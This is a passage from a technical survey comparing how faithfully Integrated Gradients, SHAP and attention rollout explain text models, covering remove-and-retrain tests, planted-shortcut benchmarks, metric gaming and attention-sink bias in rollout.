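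Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") for images, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to text. The evaluator masks the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest in every example of a dataset, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its performance. The evaluator then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and does the same with randomly chosen tokens. If the attribution is faithful, masking its top-ranked tokens should lower performance more than masking random ones.

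Redundant words can make the test misleading. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely only on "great", and a faithful attribution would assign importance only to that word. If the evaluator masks "great", a new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so performance stays high and the attribution looks unfaithful.

Recursive ROAR deals with this by recomputing the attributions after each round. The new model relies on "liked", so a faithful attribution ranks that word highest and the next round masks it. Madsen and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same useful information. With a linear model's weights as the attribution, Recursive ROAR matched the result of removing the inputs in the correct order, but ordinary ROAR did not. On a dataset of diabetes medical records, plain gradients scored as faithful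 only under the recursive version.

Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no attribution method was consistently best. Integrated Gradients rarely improved on plain gradients enough to justify the extra computation. The study left out SHAP because it takes too much computation, and it did not test attention rollout.

ROAR shows whether the selected words contained information that a new model needs to learn the task, but not how the deployed model used them, because every score comes from a retrained model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining leaks the correct label. The positions of the masks depend on an explanation, so a new model may learn to infer the label from them.

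#### Fine-tuning on damaged inputs

F-Fidelity, a method by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to adapt it to altered inputs before the test. According to *ICE*, this tests whether the model would be faithful if it understood such inputs, while a test on the unmodified model shows whether it is faithful as deployed. The unmodified model is the relevant one for auditing a model already in use. Fine-tuning also takes hours per dataset, while *ICE* takes minutes.

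Hase and colleagues propose similar training but apply it to the model that people will use. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets, but it improved accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal operators.

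For Integrated Gradients, the training also improved sufficiency on all five datasets in the main comparison but worsened comprehensiveness on four of them. On BoolQ, for example, sufficiency improved from 20.8 to 9.1 percentage points, while comprehensiveness worsened from 16.8 to 12.2. Explanation scores from a specially trained model are therefore not interchangeable with scores from an ordinary one.

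The same comparison included random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. For ordinary BoolQ models, its comprehensiveness was 55.8, more than three times that of Integrated Gradients. Random search is much harder to beat than a random control, which represents a typical random set. It reached only 31.6 on the specially trained models. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text makes it easier to find some combination of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A high score on an ordinary model can therefore come partly from exploiting its erratic behaviour on such text.

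#### Training with masks from the start

Madsen and colleagues also train the model to tolerate missing words. BERT-style models usually learn with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, but a removal test may mask any share of them, from none to all. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact and masks each text in the other half at a random rate between 0% and 100%.

They then check whether the masked test texts are familiar to the model by comparing its internal values on each text with the distribution of those values on randomly masked validation texts. This yields a p-value for the hypothesis that the masked test texts are in-distribution. A low p-value would indicate that they are not, but the test cannot prove that they are.

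The faithfulness test that follows is Recursive ROAR without the retraining. The evaluator masks the tokens with the highest attribution, recomputes the attribution, masks more and compares the model's performance with random masking at each step. The experiments covered nine attribution methods on RoBERTa models and 16 datasets. Methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful after masked fine-tuning and generally did better than gradient-based ones. The test may favour masking-based methods because it also masks words.

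If developers deploy this version of the model, the test measures the deployed model directly, on a single input if necessary. Otherwise, it measures a substitute for the deployed model, as ROAR does.

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, applied the idea to pre-training. Its language model Steerling-8B, which it described in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, learns by restoring masked tokens, at masking rates that vary across the text. Through this training, the mask token, which ordinary text generators lack, comes to mean "no information at this position".

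In the paper's definition of faithfulness, validity is the condition that training covered the interventions in the test, and agreement is the condition that the scores predict their effects:

$$\big|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}\big| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the output logit, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change implied by the scores and $\xi$ is the chosen tolerance.

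Unlike comprehensiveness, agreement depends on the sizes of the scores. In the toy model $F = p\,q^3 + 0.6\,r + 0\cdot m$, removing $p$ lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives $p$ a score of 0.25, so its prediction is off by 0.75. The Shapley value of $p$ is 0.5, so its prediction is off by 0.5, and the Shapley error is no larger than this for any set of removed tokens. With a tolerance of 0.5, the Shapley values satisfy agreement and Integrated Gradients does not, although Integrated Gradients had the better comprehensiveness. Rollout scores are not in units of the output, so they can't be used to predict how much the output will change.

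Steerling satisfies validity when an evaluator masks tokens, and the result applies to the model that users run. Its input attributions, however, come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask embedding as the reference input. Training covers only the two ends of the path from mask to word, because the model sees masks and real tokens but no vectors between them. The paper nevertheless describes the path as consisting of states that the model knows from training. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the model's built-in concept layer, and none tests agreement, meaning whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a word.

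## Checking the metrics where the right answer is known

Removal tests let researchers score an attribution without knowing which words the model used. To check both the attributions and the metrics, they build cases where they know the important words beforehand.

Words that people mark as relevant can't serve as the right answer, because a model may rely on other words. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of the surname "Kolstad", which occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, and one attribution method highlighted it, but the human annotator did not. Researchers therefore control either what the model learns or how the text is put together.

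### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as judging a film review by the phrase "3 out of 10" and ignoring the rest. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in SST2 and IMDB film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used invented tokens that occur nowhere else in the data:

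- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant a shortcut, they copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions and label each copy by the rule, regardless of the original text. These copies make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model has to learn the combination.

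Changing the labels matters because, as *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) explains, a model could otherwise reach high accuracy from the original text and ignore the planted token, even if the token predicted the label perfectly.

Two checks confirm that the models rely on the shortcut. Models trained on data containing the shortcut averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on test texts that all contain it. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which is no better than guessing, so the other words do not reveal the label.

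The evaluator then measures precision, the share of the shortcut's $k$ tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. The Integrated Gradients scores explain the logit.

| Attribution | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
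|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding reference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) reference | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

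The gradient norm is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Integrated Gradients finds all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but misses many in BERT, where its results also depend heavily on the reference input.

The output scale matters too. With the mask reference, explaining BERT's probability instead of its logit lowered average single-token precision from 0.80 to 0.52. Raising the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 rarely changed the results, so a poor approximation of the integral does not seem to explain the failures on BERT. With the zero reference, Integrated Gradients had the same precision on BERT as multiplying each embedding by its gradient, in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

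A gradient is a list of numbers for each token, and how software reduces that list to one score can determine how well the method performs. The gradient norm treats the list as a vector and takes its length. Averaging the numbers instead lets positive and negative values cancel, and it lowered BERT's single-token precision from 0.99 to 0.41.

Precision doesn't show how far down the ranking a missed token is. For the LSTM with ordered pairs in Wikipedia comments, the averaged gradient had a higher precision than the gradient norm (0.60 against 0.56), but a reader would have to go through 21 tokens on average to find both planted tokens, compared with 13 for the norm. Precision also doesn't test how an attribution divides the credit between tokens. Scores of 0.25 and 0.75 for a pair would give the same precision as 0.5 and 0.5. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP or attention rollout.

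### Joining texts from different classes

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model. To test attributions on an existing classifier, Poerner and colleagues joined fragments of documents from different classes. An attribution passed if the word with the highest score for the predicted class came from a fragment of that class. They also used subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines which word matters. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because of "link", so a model that predicts the verb's number correctly should be relying on that word.

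*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) extended the joined-text test to use all the scores. The test builds a "mosaic" from sentences that the model classifies correctly on their own. Half come from the class being explained and half from other classes, in random order with a separator token between them. Scores in favour of the class should fall on its own sentences, and scores against it on the others.

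For each sentence $i$, let $P_i$ be the sum of its positive scores divided by its number of tokens, and let $N_i$ be the same for the absolute values of its negative scores. If $C$ is the set of sentences from the class being explained, then

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} P_i + \sum_{i \notin C} N_i}{\sum_i (P_i + N_i)}.$$

The formula printed in the paper keeps negative scores negative, but the result is a proportion only if we use their absolute values. Suppose we are explaining the positive class, and a positive sentence has $P = 0.20$ and $N = 0.05$ while a negative one has $P = 0.02$ and $N = 0.18$. The score is $(0.20 + 0.18)/(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.18) = 0.38/0.45 = 0.84$. Random attributions score about 0.5 on average.

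The experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two sets of film reviews and a set of tweets labelled with six emotions.

| Dataset | Mosaics | Sentences or reviews in each | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,746 | 4 | 0.918 | 0.902 | About 0.5 |
| IMDB | 7,014 | 2 | 0.830 | 0.852 | About 0.5 |
| Emotion | 1,202 | 4 | 0.943 | 0.845 | About 0.5 |

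The other four were plain gradients, gradients multiplied by embeddings, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Integrated Gradients did best overall, although LIME beat it on IMDB. It worked with every special token that Mariotti and colleagues tried as a reference input, and it worked best with the unknown-word token. When they replaced the trained SST-2 model with a randomly initialised one, the average for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should if the scores reflect what the model has learned.

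This result is compatible with the poor precision of Integrated Gradients on BERT, because TextFocus only checks whether scores fall in the right sentence. An attribution could get a perfect 1 by giving every word in the positive sentences the same positive score and every word in the negative sentences the same negative score, which would not identify the important words within each sentence.

The near-random results also need careful interpretation. GradientSHAP is only one approximation to SHAP, so its failure is weak evidence about KernelSHAP or Partition SHAP. It failed even though Mariotti and colleagues kept adding samples until its completeness error was below 1%, which is further evidence that completeness does not guarantee faithfulness. Their gradient method averages the numbers in each token's gradient, which worked badly in the tests with planted shortcuts. DeepLIFT had been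 one of the most consistent methods in earlier tests by Poerner and colleagues, but those tests used recurrent and convolutional networks instead of transformers.

Attention rollout was not among the six methods, and the test would not suit it. Rollout's scores are never negative and don't depend on the class being explained, so its TextFocus scores for the two classes in a mosaic would always add up to 1. Their average would be 0.5 however well rollout located the words that the model used.

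The test also assumes that each sentence contains evidence only for its own class. A mostly positive review may criticise the acting, and an attribution that correctly counts the criticism as negative evidence would receive a lower score. Joining sentences could also change how the model processes them. Mariotti and colleagues checked this by repeating one sentence several times in a mosaic. The word rankings from the sentence's different positions had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, so position had little effect.

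### How often a metric favours the better attribution

If researchers know that one attribution is more faithful than another, they can also test the metrics. Chan and colleagues call the result diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and two attributions $u$ and $v$ of the same output, it is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ gives $u$ the better score when $u$ really is more faithful. Their comparison of six metrics on BERT, in which comprehensiveness came first, estimated this probability by pairing real attributions with random scores.

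On a convolutional network, the ranking was comprehensiveness (75.5%), sufficiency (75.1%), monotonicity (74.9%), correlation (71.0%), the fraction of tokens needed to change the class (64.0%) and the class change after one removal (10.5%). This matches the previous ranking except that correlation and the fraction of tokens swapped places. The top three scores are too close to rank with confidence, and monotonicity had the highest diagnosticity on two of the three datasets.

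Chan and colleagues prove that if the real attribution in each pair is more faithful than the random scores with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small because real attributions use information from the model. But if random scores were more faithful in even 5% of pairs, the estimate could be off by up to five points, which is more than the gap of about three points between comprehensiveness and monotonicity on BERT.

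*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) avoids this assumption by editing facts that a model has learned. It tests metrics for explanations written as sentences rather than as token scores. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. A good metric should give the first model's explanation a better score if it says she is a researcher than if it says she is a lawyer.

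Many of the metrics did no better than the 50% expected by chance. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, significantly beat chance in five of eight tests. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with ellipses, had a diagnosticity of 0.008 on the fact-checking task with the Qwen model when it counted only changed answers, and 0.824 when it measured the change in the prediction score. Counting only changed answers produces tied scores, a problem shared by the class-change metric for token attributions. The edits did not always work, particularly on the analogy task, so some of the supposedly known answers may be wrong.

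High diagnosticity shows that a metric can distinguish real explanations from poor ones, but not that it measures the right thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how far the output changes predicted by an attribution are from the real changes. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves open which altered inputs to test, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. These choices have to be based on the explanation's purpose, not on a comparison with random scores.

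### Searching for the best score

If a metric defines how good an attribution is, researchers could search for the attribution with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022) raise this objection in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* and show that the search is practical.

Some metrics can be maximized without a search. An attribution that scores each token by how much the output falls when that token alone is removed always does as well as possible on the correlation metric. In the toy model, it would give $p$, $q$, $r$ and $m$ scores of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. The correlation is perfect, but the scores add up to 2.6 when the output is only 1.6.

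Zhou and Shah use beam search, as in normalized AOPC, to search for the ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The table gives the results for a RoBERTa classifier on SST film reviews.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
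| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| One-word removal | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search beat every attribution method on both metrics. Keeping 100 partial rankings took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one took 0.38 seconds and still gave a better difference (0.697) than LIME. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who judges explanations by these metrics alone has no reason to prefer the other methods.

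One reply is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. With the word rankings from their search, removing 25.2% of the words changed the predicted class, the smallest fraction for any method (LIME's was 28.1%), although the search had not optimised for that metric. But LIME did better on the correlation metric (0.527 against 0.438). They also added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking that exploits quirks of the model should lose its advantage after small changes. The rankings from the search got worse slightly faster than the others but stayed ahead.

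*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger case for the reply. They put a wrapper around a classifier that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the top-scored words or lacks them. For complete texts, the wrapper returns the original output, so predictions and attributions normally stay the same. It sets the confidence in the predicted class to 1 if the text contains only the top-scored words, and to 0 if those words are missing.

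The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients on BoolQ from 0.03 to 0.73. On film reviews, random attributions with the wrapper scored 0.65, while LIME, the best real method without it, scored 0.38.

The wrapper result shows that comprehensiveness can rise a lot without the explanation improving. The random search by Hase and colleagues suggested that this may also happen, to a lesser degree, with ordinary models. The wrapper result does not show that Zhou and Shah's attributions are unfaithful, because they change only the attribution, whereas the wrapper changes the model.

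A metric is therefore more useful as a check than as a target. A good comprehensiveness score is some evidence that an attribution method finds words the model uses if the method was designed without regard to comprehensiveness, but if a search chose the attribution for its comprehensiveness, the score mainly shows that the search worked. *DeepFaith* (2025) derives a training objective for an explainer from a framework covering ten faithfulness metrics and offers it as a substitute for known answers, so good scores on those metrics would be weak evidence that its explanations are faithful.

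The objection still applies to how researchers use these metrics. If LIME beats Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness, its ranking is not necessarily right, since a search can find a ranking that beats both. A search-based attribution may also be good, but showing this requires a different kind of test. Planted shortcuts can provide one because the evaluator knows the right answer and the search has no access to it. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that the search produces only a ranking, so it cannot predict how much removing a word will change the output.

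### One planted token or many

Zhou and Shah also ran planted tests, with increasingly complex shortcuts. They gave the reviews random labels, then inserted either one word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", or a whole sentence, such as "A total waste of time." In a third version, they replaced common words and punctuation throughout the text, using "a", "in" and full stops for one label and "the", "on" and commas for the other. This changed 27% of the words on average. The table gives precision when the texts of both classes contained planted words.

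| Attribution | One word | One sentence | Replacements throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient norm | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Several methods scored perfectly or nearly perfectly when the shortcut was a single word, but none exceeded 0.72 on the other shortcuts. A model that relies on one obvious token is easier to explain than one that combines many. Passing the single-word test is therefore little evidence that a method works on ordinary text, though failing it is a serious weakness.

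Part of the drop may come from errors in the ground truth. When a planted sentence or a set of replacements gives away the label, the model doesn't need all of it. It might use only "waste" and ignore "a" and "of", or look only for commas. A faithful attribution would then rank only those tokens highly, and the test would penalise it for leaving out the rest. The model's accuracy would not reveal this, because it would be close to 100% either way. Richer shortcuts therefore make the test harder and more realistic than a single planted token does, but they also make the ground truth less certain.

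Other experiments suggest that spread-out evidence is harder to attribute. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B by masking tokens. Several did well on factual questions and reading comprehension, where one short passage contains the answer. On IMDb reviews, where many words convey the sentiment, every method except the paper's own did much worse. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Integrated Gradients concentrated on the trigger when it was a planted word. When the trigger was the length of the text, no token was the right answer, and the high scores spread over the region around and after the length limit.

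*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods on text generators, using prompts built so that the correct attribution is known. Most of the examples in the prompt fit more than one rule, and a single example shows which rule is correct, so the attribution should identify that example. A simple method worked best, and gradient-based methods generally had more trouble with larger models. Good results on BERT-sized classifiers may therefore not carry over to large generators, even when one part of the input determines the answer.

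## How the three methods compare and why their scores differ

Only one of the studies discussed here runs a removal test of both Integrated Gradients and attention rollout on a large language model, and Integrated Gradients did far better. How SHAP compares is less clear, because researchers often leave it out of tests on large models to save compute.

### The measured comparisons

That study, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), replaces tokens with a fixed value in two orders, highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, and records the model's output along the way. A method's score is the area between the two output curves. A good ranking gives a large positive area, because the output falls quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. Random rankings score about zero. A negative score means that replacing the supposedly unimportant tokens lowered the output more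 than replacing the supposedly important ones.

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) measured AOPC and log-odds for rollout on several classifiers, removing between 10% and 90% of the tokens. The table combines these results with Huang and Chan's, which are for raw last-layer attention instead of rollout, and with two results from earlier sections that include SHAP.

| Study | Model and data | Metric (better) | Removal operator | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Attention | Random |
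|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Area between curves (higher) | Fixed value | 1.23 | – | Rollout −0.64 | −0.01 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Area between curves (higher) | Fixed value | 4.05 | – | Rollout −3.49 | −0.07 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Area between curves (higher) | Fixed value | 1.54 | 4.71 | Rollout 1.31 | 0.01 |
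| Han and colleagues | BERT, four sets of reviews | AOPC (higher) | Removal | – | – | Rollout 0.32 | – |
| Han and colleagues | BERT, four sets of reviews | Log-odds (lower) | Removal | – | – | Rollout 0.56 | – |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, four sets of reviews | AOPC (higher) | Removal | – | – | Rollout 0.16 | – |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, four sets of reviews | Log-odds (lower) | Removal | – | – | Rollout 0.66 | – |
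| Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B, three datasets | Deletion, class flips (higher) | Removal | 0.245 | – | Raw 0.276 | 0.231 |
| Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B, three datasets | Insertion, class flips (lower) | Removal | 0.153 | – | Raw 0.152 | 0.213 |
| Huang and Chan | Mistral 7B, three datasets | Deletion, class flips (higher) | Removal | 0.252 | – | Raw 0.302 | 0.238 |
| Huang and Chan | Mistral 7B, three datasets | Insertion, class flips (lower) | Removal | 0.152 | – | Raw 0.143 | 0.224 |
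| Zhou and Shah | RoBERTa, SST | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Removal | 0.525 | 0.612 | – | 0.218 |
| Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh | Fine-tuned Gemma 2B, SST-2 | Tokens masked before a flip (lower) | Rewriting | 45.7% | 44.1% | – | 44.6% |

The only row with all three methods is for an image classifier. On that model, KernelSHAP scored about three times as high as Integrated Gradients, and attention rollout scored slightly below Integrated Gradients. Achtibat and colleagues did not run KernelSHAP on the language models because of the computation it requires, so this order may not hold for text.

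Rollout's negative scores on Llama 2 mean that its ranking was worse than random. Han and colleagues' results for the same model are consistent with this. Removing the tokens that rollout ranked lowest reduced the output more (an average AOPC of 0.23) than removing those it ranked highest (0.16).

In the study by Han and colleagues, rollout and raw attention have identical scores for Llama 2 on every dataset, which suggests a problem in the software. Code written for BERT reads the scores from the first position. In a text generator such as Llama 2, that position can attend only to itself, so with this code both methods would give the first token a score of 1 and all the others 0. If this happened, the study's Llama 2 results are weak evidence about rollout. Achtibat and colleagues tuned rollout's settings on part of the data before the test, so their scores deserve more weight.

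On BERT, rollout did worse than the raw attention it was designed to improve on, with an average AOPC of 0.32 against 0.39. The study has no random control, so it does not show whether either method beat chance. Its log-odds values are positive, although the formula in the paper gives negative numbers when the probability falls. The values can be used to rank the methods within the study, but they are not comparable with log-odds from other studies.

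Huang and Chan's results are much closer together, and the order of the methods depends on the task and the model. For Llama on IMDb, raw attention had a deletion score of 0.257, while Integrated Gradients (0.169) fell slightly below random scores (0.177). On BoolQ, Integrated Gradients (0.285) beat attention (0.239). Averaged over five datasets, Integrated Gradients was ahead of raw attention on both π-Soft metrics for one of the two models and slightly behind on both for the other. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, attention led on both metrics, and Integrated Gradients had a smaller π-Soft-NC area (0.366) than random scores (0.377).

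Gradient methods that need less computation often did as well as Integrated Gradients. Multiplying each embedding by its gradient gave an average deletion score of 0.265 on the 8B Llama model, better than Integrated Gradients. Huang and Chan used only 16 points along the path for Integrated Gradients, so this result may understate how well it can perform.

Three of these studies also introduce a new method that does well in the study's own tests. Contrast-CAT, which compares the model's internal activations with those for texts of other classes, had an average AOPC of 0.70 on BERT. It generates many heat maps and discards those that do poorly on a deletion test. Without that step, the AOPC was 0.56. Much of the method's lead therefore comes from selecting explanations with the same kind of test that is later used to score them.

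### Studies that ran all three methods

*Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) tested Integrated Gradients, SHAP and rollout on models that read molecules as strings of characters and predict whether they cause mutations. The same molecule can be written as many valid strings, so the study measured how consistent an atom's score was across strings, rather than the effect of removing characters. Rollout and raw attention varied least between strings, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP were among the methods that varied most.

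This does not make rollout more faithful, because a method that gave every atom the same score would be perfectly consistent. Untrained models also produced about as much variation as trained ones. Hartog and colleagues measured the share of the total score that fell on chemical groups that experts associate with mutations. It was about 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP and similar or slightly lower for rollout, but it was much the same for random models.

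It is also unclear whether the study tested standard rollout. The formula in the paper multiplies each attention matrix by the identity instead of adding it, which leaves out the residual connection. It then averages each token's weights over the positions it attends to. Those weights sum to one, so the formula would give every token the same score. The reported scores vary, so the software must have computed something else.

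Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared the same three methods on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and judged Integrated Gradients the most reliable. But Kancharla gave no scores and assessed faithfulness by eye, asking whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, which is plausibility under this report's definitions. Kancharla also had to reshape the inputs to run KernelSHAP and used it mainly for qualitative analysis.

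The older comparisons are now mostly of historical interest. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) tested sampled Shapley values, LIME and several gradient methods, but not Integrated Gradients or rollout. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared rollout with Integrated Gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT and two approximations to SHAP. It measured how closely the methods' rankings agreed, as did a 2022 follow-up by Neely and colleagues. Agreement cannot show which method is right, because two methods can share an error.

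Outside language, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients and attention rollout on models of gene activity by masking genes. Integrated Gradients scored higher in two of three comparisons (1.16 against 0.02, and 0.07 against −0.00) but much lower in the third (−1.58 against 0.89).

### What rollout leaves out

Doubts about attention as an explanation predate rollout. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could leave the predictions of recurrent networks with a single attention layer almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model would not necessarily produce the weights substituted by hand for one text, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Sarpong and Commey summarise the dispute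 as one about uniqueness, since the output does not determine the attention weights.

Rollout's main problem is that it ignores much of what happens to the information that attention weights move. It matters less that different weights would have given the same answer, because the model did use the weights it had.

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights and leaves out the value vectors $x_jW$ that they multiply. If a head gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "awful" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the head adds a vector of length 0.08 for "the" and 1.0 for "awful". Rollout would still score "the" four times as high as "awful".

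Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-1.5, a sentence about where ice bears live, and it answered "Arctic". When they switched off one feed-forward neuron associated with cold and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store instead. The input and the attention weights in the earlier layers were the same, so rollout could reflect the change only through its effect on attention in later layers.

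Rollout scores are also never negative, and they don't depend on the output class. When Han and colleagues compared rollout's token rankings for two different classes, the rank correlation was 1.00 on every BERT dataset.

#### Attention sinks

In generators, rollout is also biased towards the start of the text, because causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, make this bias worse. They arise because the softmax forces each head's weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. The sink is usually the first token because every later position can attend to it.

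Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) described the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they removed the first few tokens from the model's memory during long generation, its predictions became much worse. When they replaced those tokens with line breaks, the model predicted text almost as well as before, which shows that having tokens in those positions mattered much more than which tokens they were.

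Rollout compounds the weight on a sink from layer to layer. Suppose every later position gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in each layer. Adding the residual connection halves this to 0.4. Tracing back through the layers, 40% of the share still at later positions moves to the first token each time and never leaves it. After $L$ layers, the first token has a share of

$$1 - 0.6^L,$$

which is 0.998 for 12 layers. All the other tokens together get 0.002.

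A removal test depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, so a single attention sink would waste just one of rollout's removals. The larger problem is probably that rollout's ranking of the remaining tokens also favours early ones. In a prompted model, these often belong to the instructions, which are the same for every text.

### Repairing rollout

Several methods keep the idea of tracing information through the layers but restore some of what rollout omits.

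*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduces ALTI, which replaces each attention weight with a measure of how much the vector from position $j$ contributes to the attention block's output at position $i$. This measure accounts for the value vectors and the actual strength of the residual connection. ALTI then multiplies the layers together as rollout does, so its scores are still never negative and do not depend on the output class.

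Chefer and colleagues made rollout specific to one output in two ways, which *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) calls GenAtt and TransAtt. GenAtt multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the vector that the head adds at position $i$, this product is

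$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot (a_{ij}\,x_jW).$$

The right-hand side estimates how much the vector moved from $j$ to $i$ contributed to that output, so it includes the value vector and, through $g_i$, the effect of later layers. GenAtt discards negative products before it combines the layers, so it still cannot show evidence against an output.

TransAtt replaces the attention weight in this product with a score from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output value and works backward through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. The share a neuron receives is called its relevance. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its value of 3 is the sum of 4 and −1, the two inputs receive 8 and −2. Each layer's relevance adds up to the same total, a property called conservation.

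Sources disagree about whether TransAtt satisfies conservation. Sarpong and Commey state that it does so at each layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that it does so only by rescaling the scores afterwards. Achtibat and colleagues add that its product approximates a squared relevance, so its scores are not additive in the way SHAP's are.

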